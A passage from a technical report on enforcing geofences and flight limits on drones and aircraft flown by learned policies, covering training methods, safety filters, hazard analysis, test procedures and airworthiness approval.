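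The form of the input strongly affects how well this generalises. If the policy receives the ceiling's height and its own height, a 50 m ceiling is outside the 10 to 30 m range it was trained on. If it receives only the distance to the ceiling, 5 m below a 50 m ceiling gives the same input as 5 m below a 20 m one. The software can also cap the distance it reports, as long as the cap is longer than the drone's stopping distance. A drone that flies at up to 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs at most 40 m to stop, so the cap could be 60 m.

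Tan and colleagues provide some evidence from real flights. Their policy receives the relative position, radius and clearance of each obstacle, and the obstacles in those flights were virtual cylinders with physical objects standing in for them. The policy therefore avoided boundaries it received only as numbers, as it would a geofence. An operator could enter a circular keep-out zone the same way, but enclosing a field would take a ring of cylinders, which nobody has reported testing.

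The policy generalised better at reaching its goal than at avoiding obstacles. Training used four cylinders at least 1.4 m apart. In simulated tests with eight cylinders as little as 0.5 m apart, the drone reached its goal in 99.0% of flights, and this was the study's only criterion for success. But in the worst 5% of flights, the drone's centre went at least 19 cm inside a cylinder. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input, which adds a margin without retraining.

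Some new limits also require a new manoeuvre. An aeroplane trained against one straight wall at a time could learn to start turning 92 m before the wall, but in the right-angled corner described earlier it needs 129 m. A policy that works with every wall position in its training range may still fly out of a region whose shape was not included in training.

### Retraining with a penalty

If the limit will stay the same, an engineer can train the policy on it. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the policy breaches the limit, but the right penalty is hard to choose. If the penalty is small, a breach is still worthwhile when it saves enough time, and a large penalty can make the policy too cautious to complete its task.

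Tan and colleagues measured both effects in quadrotor policies they trained in a *differentiable simulator*, which calculates how a small change in each network weight would change the whole flight. They trained each policy in 256 simulated environments at a time and tested it in 10,240 new scenarios.

| How training treated obstacles | Flights that entered an obstacle | Flights that reached the goal |
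|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 4 | 99.23% | 100% |
| Fixed weight of 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% |
| Fixed weight of 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% |
| Adjustable weight | 0.44% | 100% |
| Penalty from an earlier navigation method | 0% | 100% |

With the same cost function, no fixed weight gave both safe flights and a high success rate. The penalty in the last row used a different cost function and worked better, with at least 66 cm of clearance in 95% of flights. But the policy trained with it tracked the desired velocity less smoothly and accurately, and in the denser scenes it reached the goal in only 58.3% of flights. So a well-designed fixed penalty can be safer than an adjustable one in the conditions it suits, but may need retuning when those conditions change.

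### An explicit limit with an adjustable multiplier

In the adjustable version, the engineer sets the permitted safety cost α, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ, called a *multiplier*. After each round of training, it updates the weight by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - \alpha)\big),$$

where C is the measured safety cost and η sets the size of the adjustment. With the study's values of η = 0.05 and α = 0.35, a cost of 0.55 raises λ by 0.01. A cost below 0.35 lowers it.

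The multiplier began at 8 and settled at 2.29. The higher fixed weight of 4 led to collisions on almost every flight, so the final value alone can't explain the result. The heavier penalty early in training probably pushed the policy towards routes around the obstacles, and the lighter one then kept it there, though Tan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

How C combines the steps of a flight is especially important for a fence. Many methods add up the cost of every step, so a long flight close to the fence can cost more than a brief flight across it. Tan and colleagues instead use

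$$C = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{\kappa c_t}\right),$$

where c_t is the cost at step t, T is the number of steps and κ is a constant. The exponential gives the worst moments most of the weight. When the team picked one flight with a collision and one without, this score ranked the collision as worse 99.8% of the time. The total cost did so 69.7% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

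Setting α did not guarantee that the policy would meet it. A cost of 0.35 corresponds to flying steadily about 26 cm from an obstacle, but the average cost in the new scenarios was 0.57, or about 14 cm. The study measured clearance from the drone's centre, so a real airframe would touch an obstacle sooner.

The policy transferred fairly well to a more detailed simulator and to a real quadrotor. In 100 flights in the detailed simulator, the deepest entry into an obstacle was 9.7 cm. The real quadrotor repeated a tenth of those test cases without entering any obstacle. On a separate 12-leg course, it had one 8 cm intrusion. These flights used motion capture and a top reference speed of 1 m/s, from which a drone braking at 5 m/s² stops in 10 cm.

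Tan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training keeps producing policies whose cost comes arbitrarily close to the permitted value. The proof requires infinitely many updates of shrinking size, but the actual training run was finite. The proof also concerns the combined cost in the simulator, so it doesn't guarantee anything about an individual flight, even a simulated one.

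### Training a policy with a certified safeguard

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, offer a stronger guarantee by making a safety filter the last layer of the policy. They first train a backup policy to bring the aircraft quickly and safely into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it. They then train the task policy, whose commands pass through the filter so that the backup policy can always still bring the aircraft safely to that region. Because the filter is differentiable, the task policy can learn how each correction affects the flight.

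The backup policy doesn't need to be proven safe, because the filter relies on it only where a forward simulation shows that the escape works. A poor backup policy makes the filter more restrictive, but it doesn't make the filter unsafe as long as the simulation's model is accurate.

In the main simulated test, a quadrotor tried to follow a vertical loop whose top was 3.5 m above the ground while staying below a 3 m ceiling. The team trained each method ten times and tested it on 10,000 flights.

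| Training method | Flights that stayed below the ceiling | Worst excess | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 47.3% | 62 cm | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty | 99.9% | 4 mm | 1.14 m |
| Adjustable multiplier | 58.6% | 1.79 m | 1.94 m |
| Certified policy | 100% | None | 0.59 m |

The adjustable multiplier did much worse here than in the obstacle study. The tasks and learning algorithms differed, so this doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, but it shows that using a multiplier method isn't enough to produce a reliable policy. The policy trained with the large penalty was almost as safe as the certified policy, but it failed on about one flight in 1,000 and followed the loop less accurately.

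The certified result holds only if the drone starts in a state from which the backup can save it and the engineer has a deterministic model of the aircraft or a differentiable simulator. The proof does not cover uncertain dynamics such as wind, and Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware.

Changing a limit also takes more work than entering a new number. When the team added a wall on either side of the loop, they redesigned the small safe region and retrained both policies. The retraining took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. The new policy stayed within all three limits on every test flight.

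### Adding a filter before or after training

The filter keeps every policy in the ceiling test safe within the model, including one that never trained with it. When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, every flight stayed below the ceiling, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the policy had trained with the filter. Training with a filter therefore improves performance rather than safety, and the gain may depend on the task and the amount of training.

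In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with a simulated drone in indoor mazes. The policy received 32 laser distance measurements, the drone's velocity, the relative position of the next waypoint and a desired velocity, and returned a horizontal acceleration. The team trained it to imitate a slower planning controller that had a map of the maze, rather than using reinforcement learning.

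The team trained some policies with a safety filter and others without one. They flew both kinds with and without the filter in six unseen narrow mazes, from six starting states in each, and repeated everything with three random seeds. Each entry in the table shows how many of the resulting 108 flights reached the goal.

| Training examples | Trained with filter, flown with it | Trained with filter, flown without it | Trained without filter, flown with it | Trained without filter, flown without it |
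|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 54 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 72 | 102 | 102 |

Six flights hit a wall, all flown without the filter by the policy that had trained with it on 10,000 examples. The other unsuccessful flights ran out of time.

With 10,000 examples, 102 of 108 flights arrived when the policy was trained with the filter, against 60 when the filter was added later. With 20,000 the order reversed, to 90 against 102. But every number in the table is a multiple of six, which suggests that flights from the six starting states in a maze usually succeeded or failed together. If so, the sample is closer to 18 combinations of maze and seed than to 108 independent flights. The difference at 10,000 examples is then 17 successes against 10, which is still good reason to expect a benefit from training with the filter when data are scarce. The reversal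 at 20,000 is 15 against 17, which could easily be chance, so the study gives little reason to expect harm when data are plentiful.

The 10,000-example results also show that an added filter can keep a policy from reaching some goals. Without the filter, the policy reached 90 goals and never hit a wall in these mazes, so the filter reduced the number of goals reached by 30 and prevented no collisions. In a larger test on 72 other mazes, the same kind of policy hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights, and adding the filter prevented every collision. An operator would need the larger test to see this benefit.

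### Why the filtered drone stopped

On one flight, a filter added after training stopped the drone before a bend, and the drone did not move again. The policy was still commanding forward acceleration, but the filter limits forward and sideways acceleration together, and the permitted command closest to the policy's was zero acceleration.

A simplified limit shows how this can happen. Suppose the filter requires a + b ≤ 0, where a is the forward acceleration and b is the sideways acceleration towards a wall, both in m/s². If the policy requests a = 1 and b = 1, the closest permitted command is a = 0 and b = 0, so the drone doesn't accelerate forward. If it requests the same forward acceleration but b = −0.4, the closest permitted command is a = 0.7 and b = −0.7, so the drone accelerates forward and away from the wall.

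Once the drone stopped, its laser measurements and waypoint no longer changed, so the policy kept commanding the same acceleration and the filter kept reducing it to zero. At the same point, the policy trained with the filter commanded a similar forward acceleration but a different sideways one, so the filter left enough forward acceleration for the drone to continue.

Software can detect a stall by checking whether the drone has stayed almost still for several seconds while the filter keeps correcting its commands. It can then choose a different waypoint, which changes the policy's input. If the goal is beyond the fence, only a new goal will help.

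The filter in this study guarantees clearance only for the predicted motion. Simulated gusts pushed some flights out of the region the filter was enforcing, even though every command satisfied it. Findeisen and colleagues have not yet flown the system on a real drone.

### When a policy comes to depend on its filter

Training with a filter can leave a policy unable to fly safely without it. In the maze study, policies that had trained with the filter arrived 24 to 36 fewer times out of 108 when it was turned off. In the ceiling test, none of the flights stayed below the ceiling when Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training.

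Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this dependence systematically in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, varying the type of safeguard, the learning algorithm and the penalty. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds and tested the agents with the safeguard on and off.

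They found that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the safeguard. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, success fell from 92% with the safeguard to 34% without it. When training also penalised each intervention, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, agents trained with this penalty did about equally well with the safeguard (89%) and without it (92%). The pendulum agents never became dependent. Results varied with the random seed even within one setting, so a single trained policy can't show whether a method causes dependence.

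A policy can come to depend on a filter because the filter hides the results of bad commands. If the policy flying the earlier drone, at 15 m/s and 30 m from a wall, requests an acceleration of 4 or 6 m/s² towards the wall, the filter changes either request to −2.5 m/s². Both requests produce the same flight and the same reward, so training does not favour the milder one. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this loss of information in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* and add that a sudden switch to a fallback controller can make learning unstable.

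One remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so the stronger request, which needs a correction of 8.5 m/s², is penalized more than the milder one, which needs 6.5 m/s². Findeisen and colleagues' training method similarly compares both the policy's original request and the filtered one with the expert's command. Cao and colleagues instead blend the policy's action with the safe one, as Guardrails does, so the policy keeps some influence until the safe action replaces its own completely. They tested their method in simulation and on a real cart balancing a pole.

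Hamilton and colleagues found that a safeguard that switched to a backup at the last moment was better for learning than one that made small corrections earlier, which complicates the case for gentle corrections. They attribute this to the agent having more freedom to explore before the switch. No study here compares both approaches on the same aircraft, so an engineer would have to try them.

Hamilton and colleagues got the best overall results by training without a safeguard and penalising breaches. They judged each method mainly by how well the agent performed with the safeguard off. That is the right test for an aircraft that will fly without a safeguard, but if the safeguard will always be on, the test puts methods that train with it at a disadvantage.

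Chiu and colleagues used a filter only in training, partly because their drones had little computing power. When the simulated filter detected an unsafe command, the reward no longer included energy use and smoothness, which left the policy free to make a sharp recovery. The finished policy flew six real quadrotors at up to 2 m/s on processors with 192 KB of memory. The drones don't depend on a filter in flight, but they also lack its guarantee.

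### Learning to work with the filter

If the filter will stay on, the policy can learn to use it well. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which a player tries to reach a line without falling, colliding or leaving a 5.2 by 3 m field. They first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force failures. They then trained the game policy with that filter active and kept the filter on during play.

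In simulated games where one robot attacked and the other defended, this method won 77.5% of its games. The best policy without a filter won 68.1%, but adding the filter after training cut its win rate to 46.0%. The filter did not make that policy safer, since it avoided violations in 69.7% of games without the filter and 69.1% with it. In a version where both robots had the same task, adding the filter made all four comparison policies safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

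Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to their policy having learned to "cooperate with the filter", whereas the other policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. The field boundary makes the game relevant to geofences, but a walking robot can stop much more easily than an aeroplane. The filter was also a learned approximation, and even the policy trained with it committed a violation in about 10% of the symmetric games and 12% of the other games.

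The real robot played ten games in each role against a person. With the filter, it completed its task in 70% of them and avoided violations in 80% as attacker and 90% as defender. The comparison policies had no filter in these trials, so the results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of training with the filter.

### Choosing an approach for a project

A team that bought its policy from a supplier may be unable to retrain it. The team can still move or limit the goal and add a filter, then fly its planned missions in simulation and count breaches, corrections and unfinished missions. If the drone completes nearly all the missions, retraining would help little and would put earlier test results in doubt. If the drone stalls, the team can then check whether a different waypoint gets it moving again.

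Retraining with the filter makes more sense when the mission keeps the aircraft near its limits. In the ceiling test, for example, the loop led the drone into the ceiling on every flight. For a survey drone that rarely comes within 50 m of its fence, the filter would intervene so rarely that training with it could hardly change the result.

The quality of the filter can matter more than whether it is added during or after training. In the ceiling test, Yun and colleagues also trained a policy with a filter whose backup was a conventional controller. Its typical position error was 1.34 m, compared with 0.59 m for the policy trained with the learned backup. Adding the learned-backup filter only after training would give an error of roughly 0.85 m, going by the reported loss of 41–45%. A team with limited time may therefore gain more from improving the backup manoeuvre than from retraining the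 policy.

How to retrain the policy depends on how often the limit changes. For a permanent ceiling, the team can train with that one value. If the fence differs at every site, the team should vary the fence during training and include the distance to it in the observation, or each new site will need a new policy.

Whichever method the team uses, it should train with several random seeds and test each policy with the filter on and off. Flights with the filter on show whether the aircraft can do its job. Flights with the filter off show how quickly the aircraft would leave the region if the filter failed, and so how soon the independent system that ends the flight would have to act.

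## Testing the safeguards and winning approval to fly

Before a learned policy flies towards a real boundary, the team must find out how the safeguards could fail. A sensible order is to analyse the hazards, attack the safeguards in simulation, repeat the tests on the flight computer, and finally fly against a practice fence. Finding a fault in the early stages is far less expensive than finding it in the air.

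### Hazard analysis

A learned policy can fly an aircraft across a fence with every part in working order, so it isn't enough to work out which parts could break, as engineers do in a traditional hazard analysis. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers instead take each command that a person or computer can give and consider four ways it could cause harm. The table applies this to a backup controller's command to turn an aeroplane away from a fence.

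| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It never comes | The monitor has a false position |
| It comes when it should not | The aircraft is too slow and stalls in the turn |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The software ignores the time the aircraft needs to roll |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The policy regains control and heads for the fence again |

The engineers then look for the reasons behind each case. Bowers and Thomas give the example of a self-landing drone that aborts a landing despite low fuel, because it infers a strong crosswind from the way it slips sideways at altitude. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, so he expects the drone to land and commands another attempt. The drone aborts again, and he is late to force a landing. The problem arose because the drone and the operator had different information,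 even though nothing had broken.

### The XQ-58A flights

On 25 July 2023, neural-network agents trained by deep reinforcement learning flew an XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, over the Eglin test range in Florida. Bowers and Thomas describe it as the first time machine-learning agents had flown a drone in Group 5, the largest US military class. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* reports that the sortie lasted three hours. The flight followed millions of hours in simulation, sorties on the X-62A, sessions with the XQ-58A's hardware connected to a simulator, and ground tests.

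The team protected the flight in three ways:

- **Aircraft mechanisms.** The jet's flight computer clipped each command to a permitted range and disabled the agent if speed or altitude passed a limit.
- **Autonomy mechanisms.** Developers had trained the agents to stay within limits, and an agent disabled itself if it exceeded them.
- **Test procedures.** The team briefed everyone on unsafe behaviour to expect and set limits at which someone would disable the agent by hand. The remote pilot could also do so at any time.

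A test conductor directed the sortie by voice, an autonomy operator loaded the agent's tasks, and a pilot in a chase aircraft reported weather and nearby traffic. When something disabled the agent, the jet automatically levelled its wings and nose, held its current speed and passed control to the remote pilot.

That manoeuvre suits a limit on altitude or speed, but it would not turn a jet away from a geofence. At 200 m/s, a jet would cover 1 km before turning if the remote pilot took 5 s to react. A turn at 60° of bank would then bring it another 2.4 km closer to the geofence.

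The squadron applied STPA before the flight, in sessions of four, five and two days. The first covered only the aircraft, and the later ones added the agents. The analysts treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and examined whether the other mechanisms could handle whatever it did. They therefore did not have to predict the agent's behaviour.

Bowers and Thomas found that the command limiters missed some unsafe combinations of inputs because they checked the size of each input separately. They give no example, but one would be a jet that is allowed to bank to 75° and to fly at 1 g. At that bank angle, a wing producing 1 g supports only about a quarter of the jet's weight, so after 5 s the jet would be falling at about 36 m/s.

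The limiters also checked each command without regard to earlier ones. Suppose the permitted load factor runs from 0 to 3 g and an agent commands 1.2, 0.8, 1.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 0.2 g in turn. All six values are within the range, so they pass unchanged while the jet pitches up and down more and more violently. The analysts recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres, which is roughly what a safety filter does.

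The altitude and speed at which the aircraft disabled the agent were also hard to change, so the team could not test this mechanism without flying the jet up to its real limits. Bowers and Thomas recommend making the limits adjustable and involving testers early enough in the design to ask for this.

The remote pilot also had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control. A pilot who misreads this may wait for the agent to act when it is not flying the jet, or assume that he is in control when he isn't.

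Bowers and Thomas call the protection "effective but imperfect". Extra test procedures could cover the gaps but tended to be heavy-handed, and some problems got only makeshift fixes because the design could no longer change. They recommend doing the analysis during design, allowing at least five days for it, and bringing testers, operators and system experts into one room.

The agents flew the jet again on 22 August, against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. King reports in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that the July flight had covered standard flying, navigation and the safety guardrails. Neither Air Force account gives the number of times a limiter clipped a command or a limit disabled an agent. The flights are good evidence that agents could fly this jet under this protection, but the public record doesn't show how much the agents needed the protection.

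### A hazard analysis for a filtered network

The XQ-58A had limiters and automatic cut-offs but no geofence filter. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) studied both kinds of safeguard together, on paper, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. They analyzed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed lead aircraft while a filter prevented collisions and kept the wingman inside a geofence. The wingman would be the X-62A or a modified Learjet, with a safety pilot aboard and safety trips like those described earlier.

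The analysis showed that someone aboard would need to enter new geofence coordinates during the flight, because conditions on a test range change. The team added a check that the aircraft has enough room, which alerts the crew to any problem before the coordinates reach the filter. They also assumed that the fence would change only while the safety pilot was flying.

One safeguard can disable another. If the filter turns the jet hard enough to reach one of the aircraft's own limits, the safety trips disconnect both the network and the filter. Hobbs and colleagues left open how much margin the filter needs to avoid this. An engineer can measure it by simulating the filter's hardest corrections and recording how close each one comes to causing a trip.

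The filter may also fail to find a safe command. Have Leash would then send an error signal that automatically gives control to the safety pilot. On a drone, the signal has to start a backup controller or end the flight.

The team wanted the wingman to stay out of the lead's jet wash and low enough for the safety pilot to see the lead, but they planned to encourage this in training rather than enforce it with the filter. They therefore required that the safety pilot know the filter gave no protection in either case.

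### Simulation with an attacker in place of the policy

Because the safeguard is designed on the assumption that the agent could do anything, engineers can test it in simulation by replacing the policy with a program that tries to breach the limit. The simplest such program accelerates straight at the fence. Others should fly along the fence and then reverse their command in a single step, dive towards the foot of a wall, slow an aeroplane until it can barely turn, or swing their commands back and forth by increasing amounts. The test should also include late, repeated and invalid commands, because faulty software can produce all of them.

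Reinforcement learning can find attacks that an engineer would not think of. The attacker's score for a flight of length T is

$$R_{\text{attack}} = -\min_{0 \le t \le T} h\big(x(t)\big),$$

so any score above zero means a breach. Fast, straight approaches may not expose a filter that ignores the delay in its own corrections, if the margin happens to be generous there. An attacker could learn to creep up to the fence, hover and then accelerate hard, which defeats such a filter, as the earlier example of a drone hovering 1 m from a wall showed.

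An attacker reaches the fence far more often than a survey drone would, so each hour of simulation tests the safeguard more. The results also remain valid when someone retrains the policy, provided the safeguard and the aircraft stay the same. But an attacker that never succeeds may be a poor one, so it helps to weaken the safeguard on purpose, for instance by shortening the margin by 5 m, and confirm that the attacker finds the gap.

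The simulation should vary wind, load, delay and position error together, as in a worst-case search. The real policy then has to fly the same scenarios, because tests with an attacker in its place can't show whether the drone still completes its mission.

### Tests on the real flight computer

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the real flight computer runs the policy and its safeguards while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and receives the commands. This reveals timing faults that an ordinary simulation does not show. Suppose a filter runs 50 times a second, so each step lasts 20 ms. If the filter usually needs 5 ms but occasionally needs 45 ms, it will sometimes be late. The delay itself is tolerable, because a drone flying at 15 m/s moves only 0.7 m in 45 ms, which the margin can absorb. But if the software sends the policy's unfiltered command whenever the filter is late, the drone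 has no protection when the calculation is hardest.

At this stage engineers can also create faults that would be reckless to create in the air. They can disconnect the satellite receiver, freeze the reported position, restart the filter halfway through a turn and cut the flight computer's power. The termination system should work in every case, including when the flight computer keeps sending normal-looking commands. The team should also confirm that each display shows who or what is actually in control, which was not the case on the XQ-58A.

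### Flying against a fence that can move

The first flights should use a practice fence, a software boundary well inside the real one. It must use the same code as the real fence, with only the coordinates changed, because a separate test mode would test different software.

The distance between the two fences has to allow for a safeguard that does nothing. Suppose a drone crosses the practice fence accelerating outwards at 5 m/s², and a safety pilot takes 2 s to take over and brake at 5 m/s². With 3 m for position error, the drone comes to rest this far outside the practice fence:

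| Speed at the practice fence | Distance before the drone stops |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 46 m |
| 10 m/s | 73 m |
| 15 m/s | 106 m |

The team should therefore begin with slow approaches and a practice fence near the middle of the field. On the first flights, the safeguard can record what it would have done without being able to act, as NASA did with Safeguard. A scripted controller then flies toward the practice fence with the safeguard active. Hobbs and colleagues planned the same step for Have Leash, and would have used a simulated lead aircraft at first so that a failure could not cause a collision. The learned policy flies only after this step, first with targets inside the practice fence and later with targets beyond it.

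Because the test fence is defined in software, a team can also rotate it to test approaches with the wind behind the drone, across its path and against it in one afternoon. The team can add a corner, or move the fence during flight to test the check on starting distance. The real fence's coordinates still need checking, since none of these flights would reveal a misplaced corner. Someone can carry a small drone around the real boundary with the motors off and confirm that h reaches zero in the right places.

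### What to record and what stops the test

The flight recorder should store the policy's observation and requested command, the filter's inputs and output, the value of h, and whether the filter was intervening. It should also store the estimated position and its uncertainty, a second position source, the wind, the mode, the fence coordinates and the software versions. All entries should be timestamped by the same clock. Hobbs and colleagues list lost data as a hazard because the crew would have to repeat the flight and take its risks again.

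The team should agree before take-off which events end a test, since people tend to try once more during a promising flight. The following rules would suit a drone with a practice fence.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The drone crosses the practice fence | Take control and land; explain the breach before flying again |
| The drone stays inside but stops several metres later than predicted | End the series and correct the model |
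| The position sources disagree by more than the assumed error | Take control and fly no more approaches |
| Nobody can tell whether the policy is in control | Disable the policy |
| The termination system stops reporting that it is ready | Land at once |
| The recorder or data link stops | Fly no more test points |

A late stop matters even without a breach, because at a higher speed the same error may carry the drone over the boundary. In Have Leash, the ground station and both crews could each stop the test, and the wingman's safety pilot had final authority. Everyone on a drone test team should also be able to stop the test without having to persuade the others first.

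### HAVE HOLIDAYS

In April 2026 the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested user-set limits on the X-62A in the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme. It ran alongside HAVE HEAT, which produced the 27 intercepts described earlier. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, mentions "enhanced safety rules to prevent autonomous vehicles from violating user-established operational limits". HAVE HOLIDAYS also put another company's autonomous agent on the jet and tested new computer chips for processing sensor data.

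The subject of HAVE HOLIDAYS is very close to a fence added after training, but the school has published hardly any results. Kohler's statement does not identify the limits or explain how the rules enforced them. It gives no number of test points, attempted breaches or actual breaches, and does not make clear whether a learned agent was flying when the team tested the rules. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), which reports that both programmes became public only on 4 August, adds no figures for the safety rules. HAVE HOLIDAYS is therefore evidence that the Air Force is working on the problem, but does not yet show that its rules keep an aircraft within the limits.

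### What a series of successes proves

Suppose a safeguard has a probability p of failing in each trial. The chance of n trials without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the breach rate. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

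Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points on the X-62A with a human pilot. Even 14 perfect results would give a bound of about 19%, so the safeguard could still fail almost one time in five. The evidence about the geofence is even weaker, because some of those points tested only altitude or load factor. If five of them had tested the geofence, the bound for it would be 45%.

The same rule works for flight hours. With no breach in T hours, the upper bound on the breach rate is 3/T per hour. Three breach-free hours, the length of the first XQ-58A sortie, would exclude only rates above one breach an hour. The table shows how much breach-free flying it takes to demonstrate the rates that regulators have set for containment.

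| Rate to demonstrate, per flight hour | Hours needed with no breach | Hours needed with one breach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Collecting 30,000 flight hours would take one drone almost three and a half years of nonstop flying, or ten drones just over two years if each flew four hours a day.

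The formula also assumes that trials are independent and representative. A hundred approaches on one calm afternoon may amount to little more than one trial if wind decides the outcome. Changing the software restarts the count, at least for whatever the change could affect.

A team can shorten the testing by counting approaches to the fence instead of flight hours. If a drone in service approaches its fence twice an hour, a rate of one breach in 10,000 hours allows the safeguard to fail once in every 20,000 approaches. Demonstrating this takes 60,000 approaches without a breach. At one approach a minute, the testing would take 1,000 hours instead of 30,000, provided the test approaches are at least as difficult as those in service.

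Using two independent safeguards greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the filter and the termination system each fail in 1 of 1,000 challenges. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million challenges, and about 3,000 tests of each are enough to support the 1-in-1,000 figures. But if both rely on the same position source, and it gives a false position that defeats them both once in 10,000 challenges, the aircraft escapes about 100 times as often as it would if the failures were unrelated. Testing each safeguard separately would probably never reveal this shared fault.

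### Replacing some of the testing with analysis

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) state in *Bridging the Gap* that traditional verification needs hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They cite a study of how many miles driverless cars would have to drive, so the figure is not an estimate for an aircraft near a geofence. But their underlying point is correct: flight testing alone cannot demonstrate very low breach rates, so analysis has to supply the rest of the evidence.

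The 30 m margin calculated earlier covers every approach at a steady 15 m/s, including untested ones, as long as the assumptions about braking, delay and position error hold. The team therefore measures these three quantities in the test flights, so each flight yields numbers instead of only showing whether a breach occurred.

If all 60 measured stops reach at least the assumed 5 m/s², the formula for successes shows only that fewer than about 5% of stops fall short. But if the measured decelerations average 6.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², then 5 m/s² is five standard deviations below the average, and a shortfall in similar conditions looks very unlikely. This conclusion depends heavily on the conditions being similar, because a worn battery or an unusually heavy load could change the braking so much that the 60 stops no longer predict it.

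| Assumption | How to check it | Consequence if it is wrong at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The drone brakes at 5 m/s² | Stops from fast, tilted flight with a heavy load and a tailwind | At 4 m/s², it stops 5.6 m outside |
| The response takes 0.3 s | Timing on the real computer at its heaviest load | At 0.5 s, it stops 3 m outside |
| Position error is at most 3 m | Comparison with an independent, more accurate source | At 10 m, it can stop 7 m outside |
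| The drone starts with room to stop | A check before the software accepts a fence | No command can prevent the breach |
| Every policy command goes through the safeguard | Inspection of the software and wiring | The safeguard gives no protection |

Analysis therefore requires a team to prove these assumptions instead of measuring the breach rate directly. This is usually the better approach, because a team can measure a braking rate in an afternoon, but a year is too short to measure a breach rate of 1 in 10,000 hours. It is a poor approach if nobody keeps checking the assumptions once the drone is in service.

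### The route to military airworthiness

US military engineers judge aircraft against MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of airworthiness criteria. Rowanhill and colleagues, who used its December 2014 edition, examined how a neural network with a safety filter could meet them. The criteria suit a controller that engineers can verify directly:

$$C \land V \;\Rightarrow\; P.$$

If the controller has the required properties C and the vehicle has the required properties V, the aircraft has the safety properties P. A large neural network makes C impractical to verify in full. With a filter, the argument becomes

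$$C' \land R \land V' \;\Rightarrow\; P,$$

where R stands for the filter's properties, and C′ and V′ are simpler requirements on the controller and vehicle. The arrow stands for a reasoned case that reviewers can dispute, not a mathematical proof.

Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed sections 14 and 15 of the handbook and found two criteria that the usual methods could not easily satisfy for a network. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazardous events. A filter only partly satisfies this criterion because it removes only the hazards its limits cover. For example, a geofence filter would not stop a policy from damaging the engine by working the throttle back and forth.

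Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the functions of the control system. Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation for this criterion. They treat keeping the aircraft within its safety limits as a main requirement of the control function. A reviewer who also wanted proof that the network can carry out its mission would need other evidence.

The whole case requires 51 pieces of evidence, including mathematical proofs, expert reviews, simulation results and checks that signals arrive on time. A team has to show that each barrier function is correct, that the aircraft can satisfy all of them at once, and that the models of the aircraft and the wind are good enough. It also has to run ordinary tests of typical and extreme scenarios. Most of this work concerns the filter and the aircraft, so a team could reuse much of it after retraining the network.

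The argument has gaps that matter for approval. Rowanhill and colleagues had no time to analyse several sections of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behaviour. They worked with an abstract design and do not report that any authority accepted it. A programme could use their argument as a template for part of its case, but would still have to persuade its own reviewers.

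### European proposals for learned components

Civil regulators are writing rules for machine learning, but the European draft does not yet cover most of the policies described here. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

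Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It includes supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without them. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later extension. This division may be awkward to apply, because learning by imitation looks like supervised learning, but RAPTOR's final network imitated policies trained by reinforcement.

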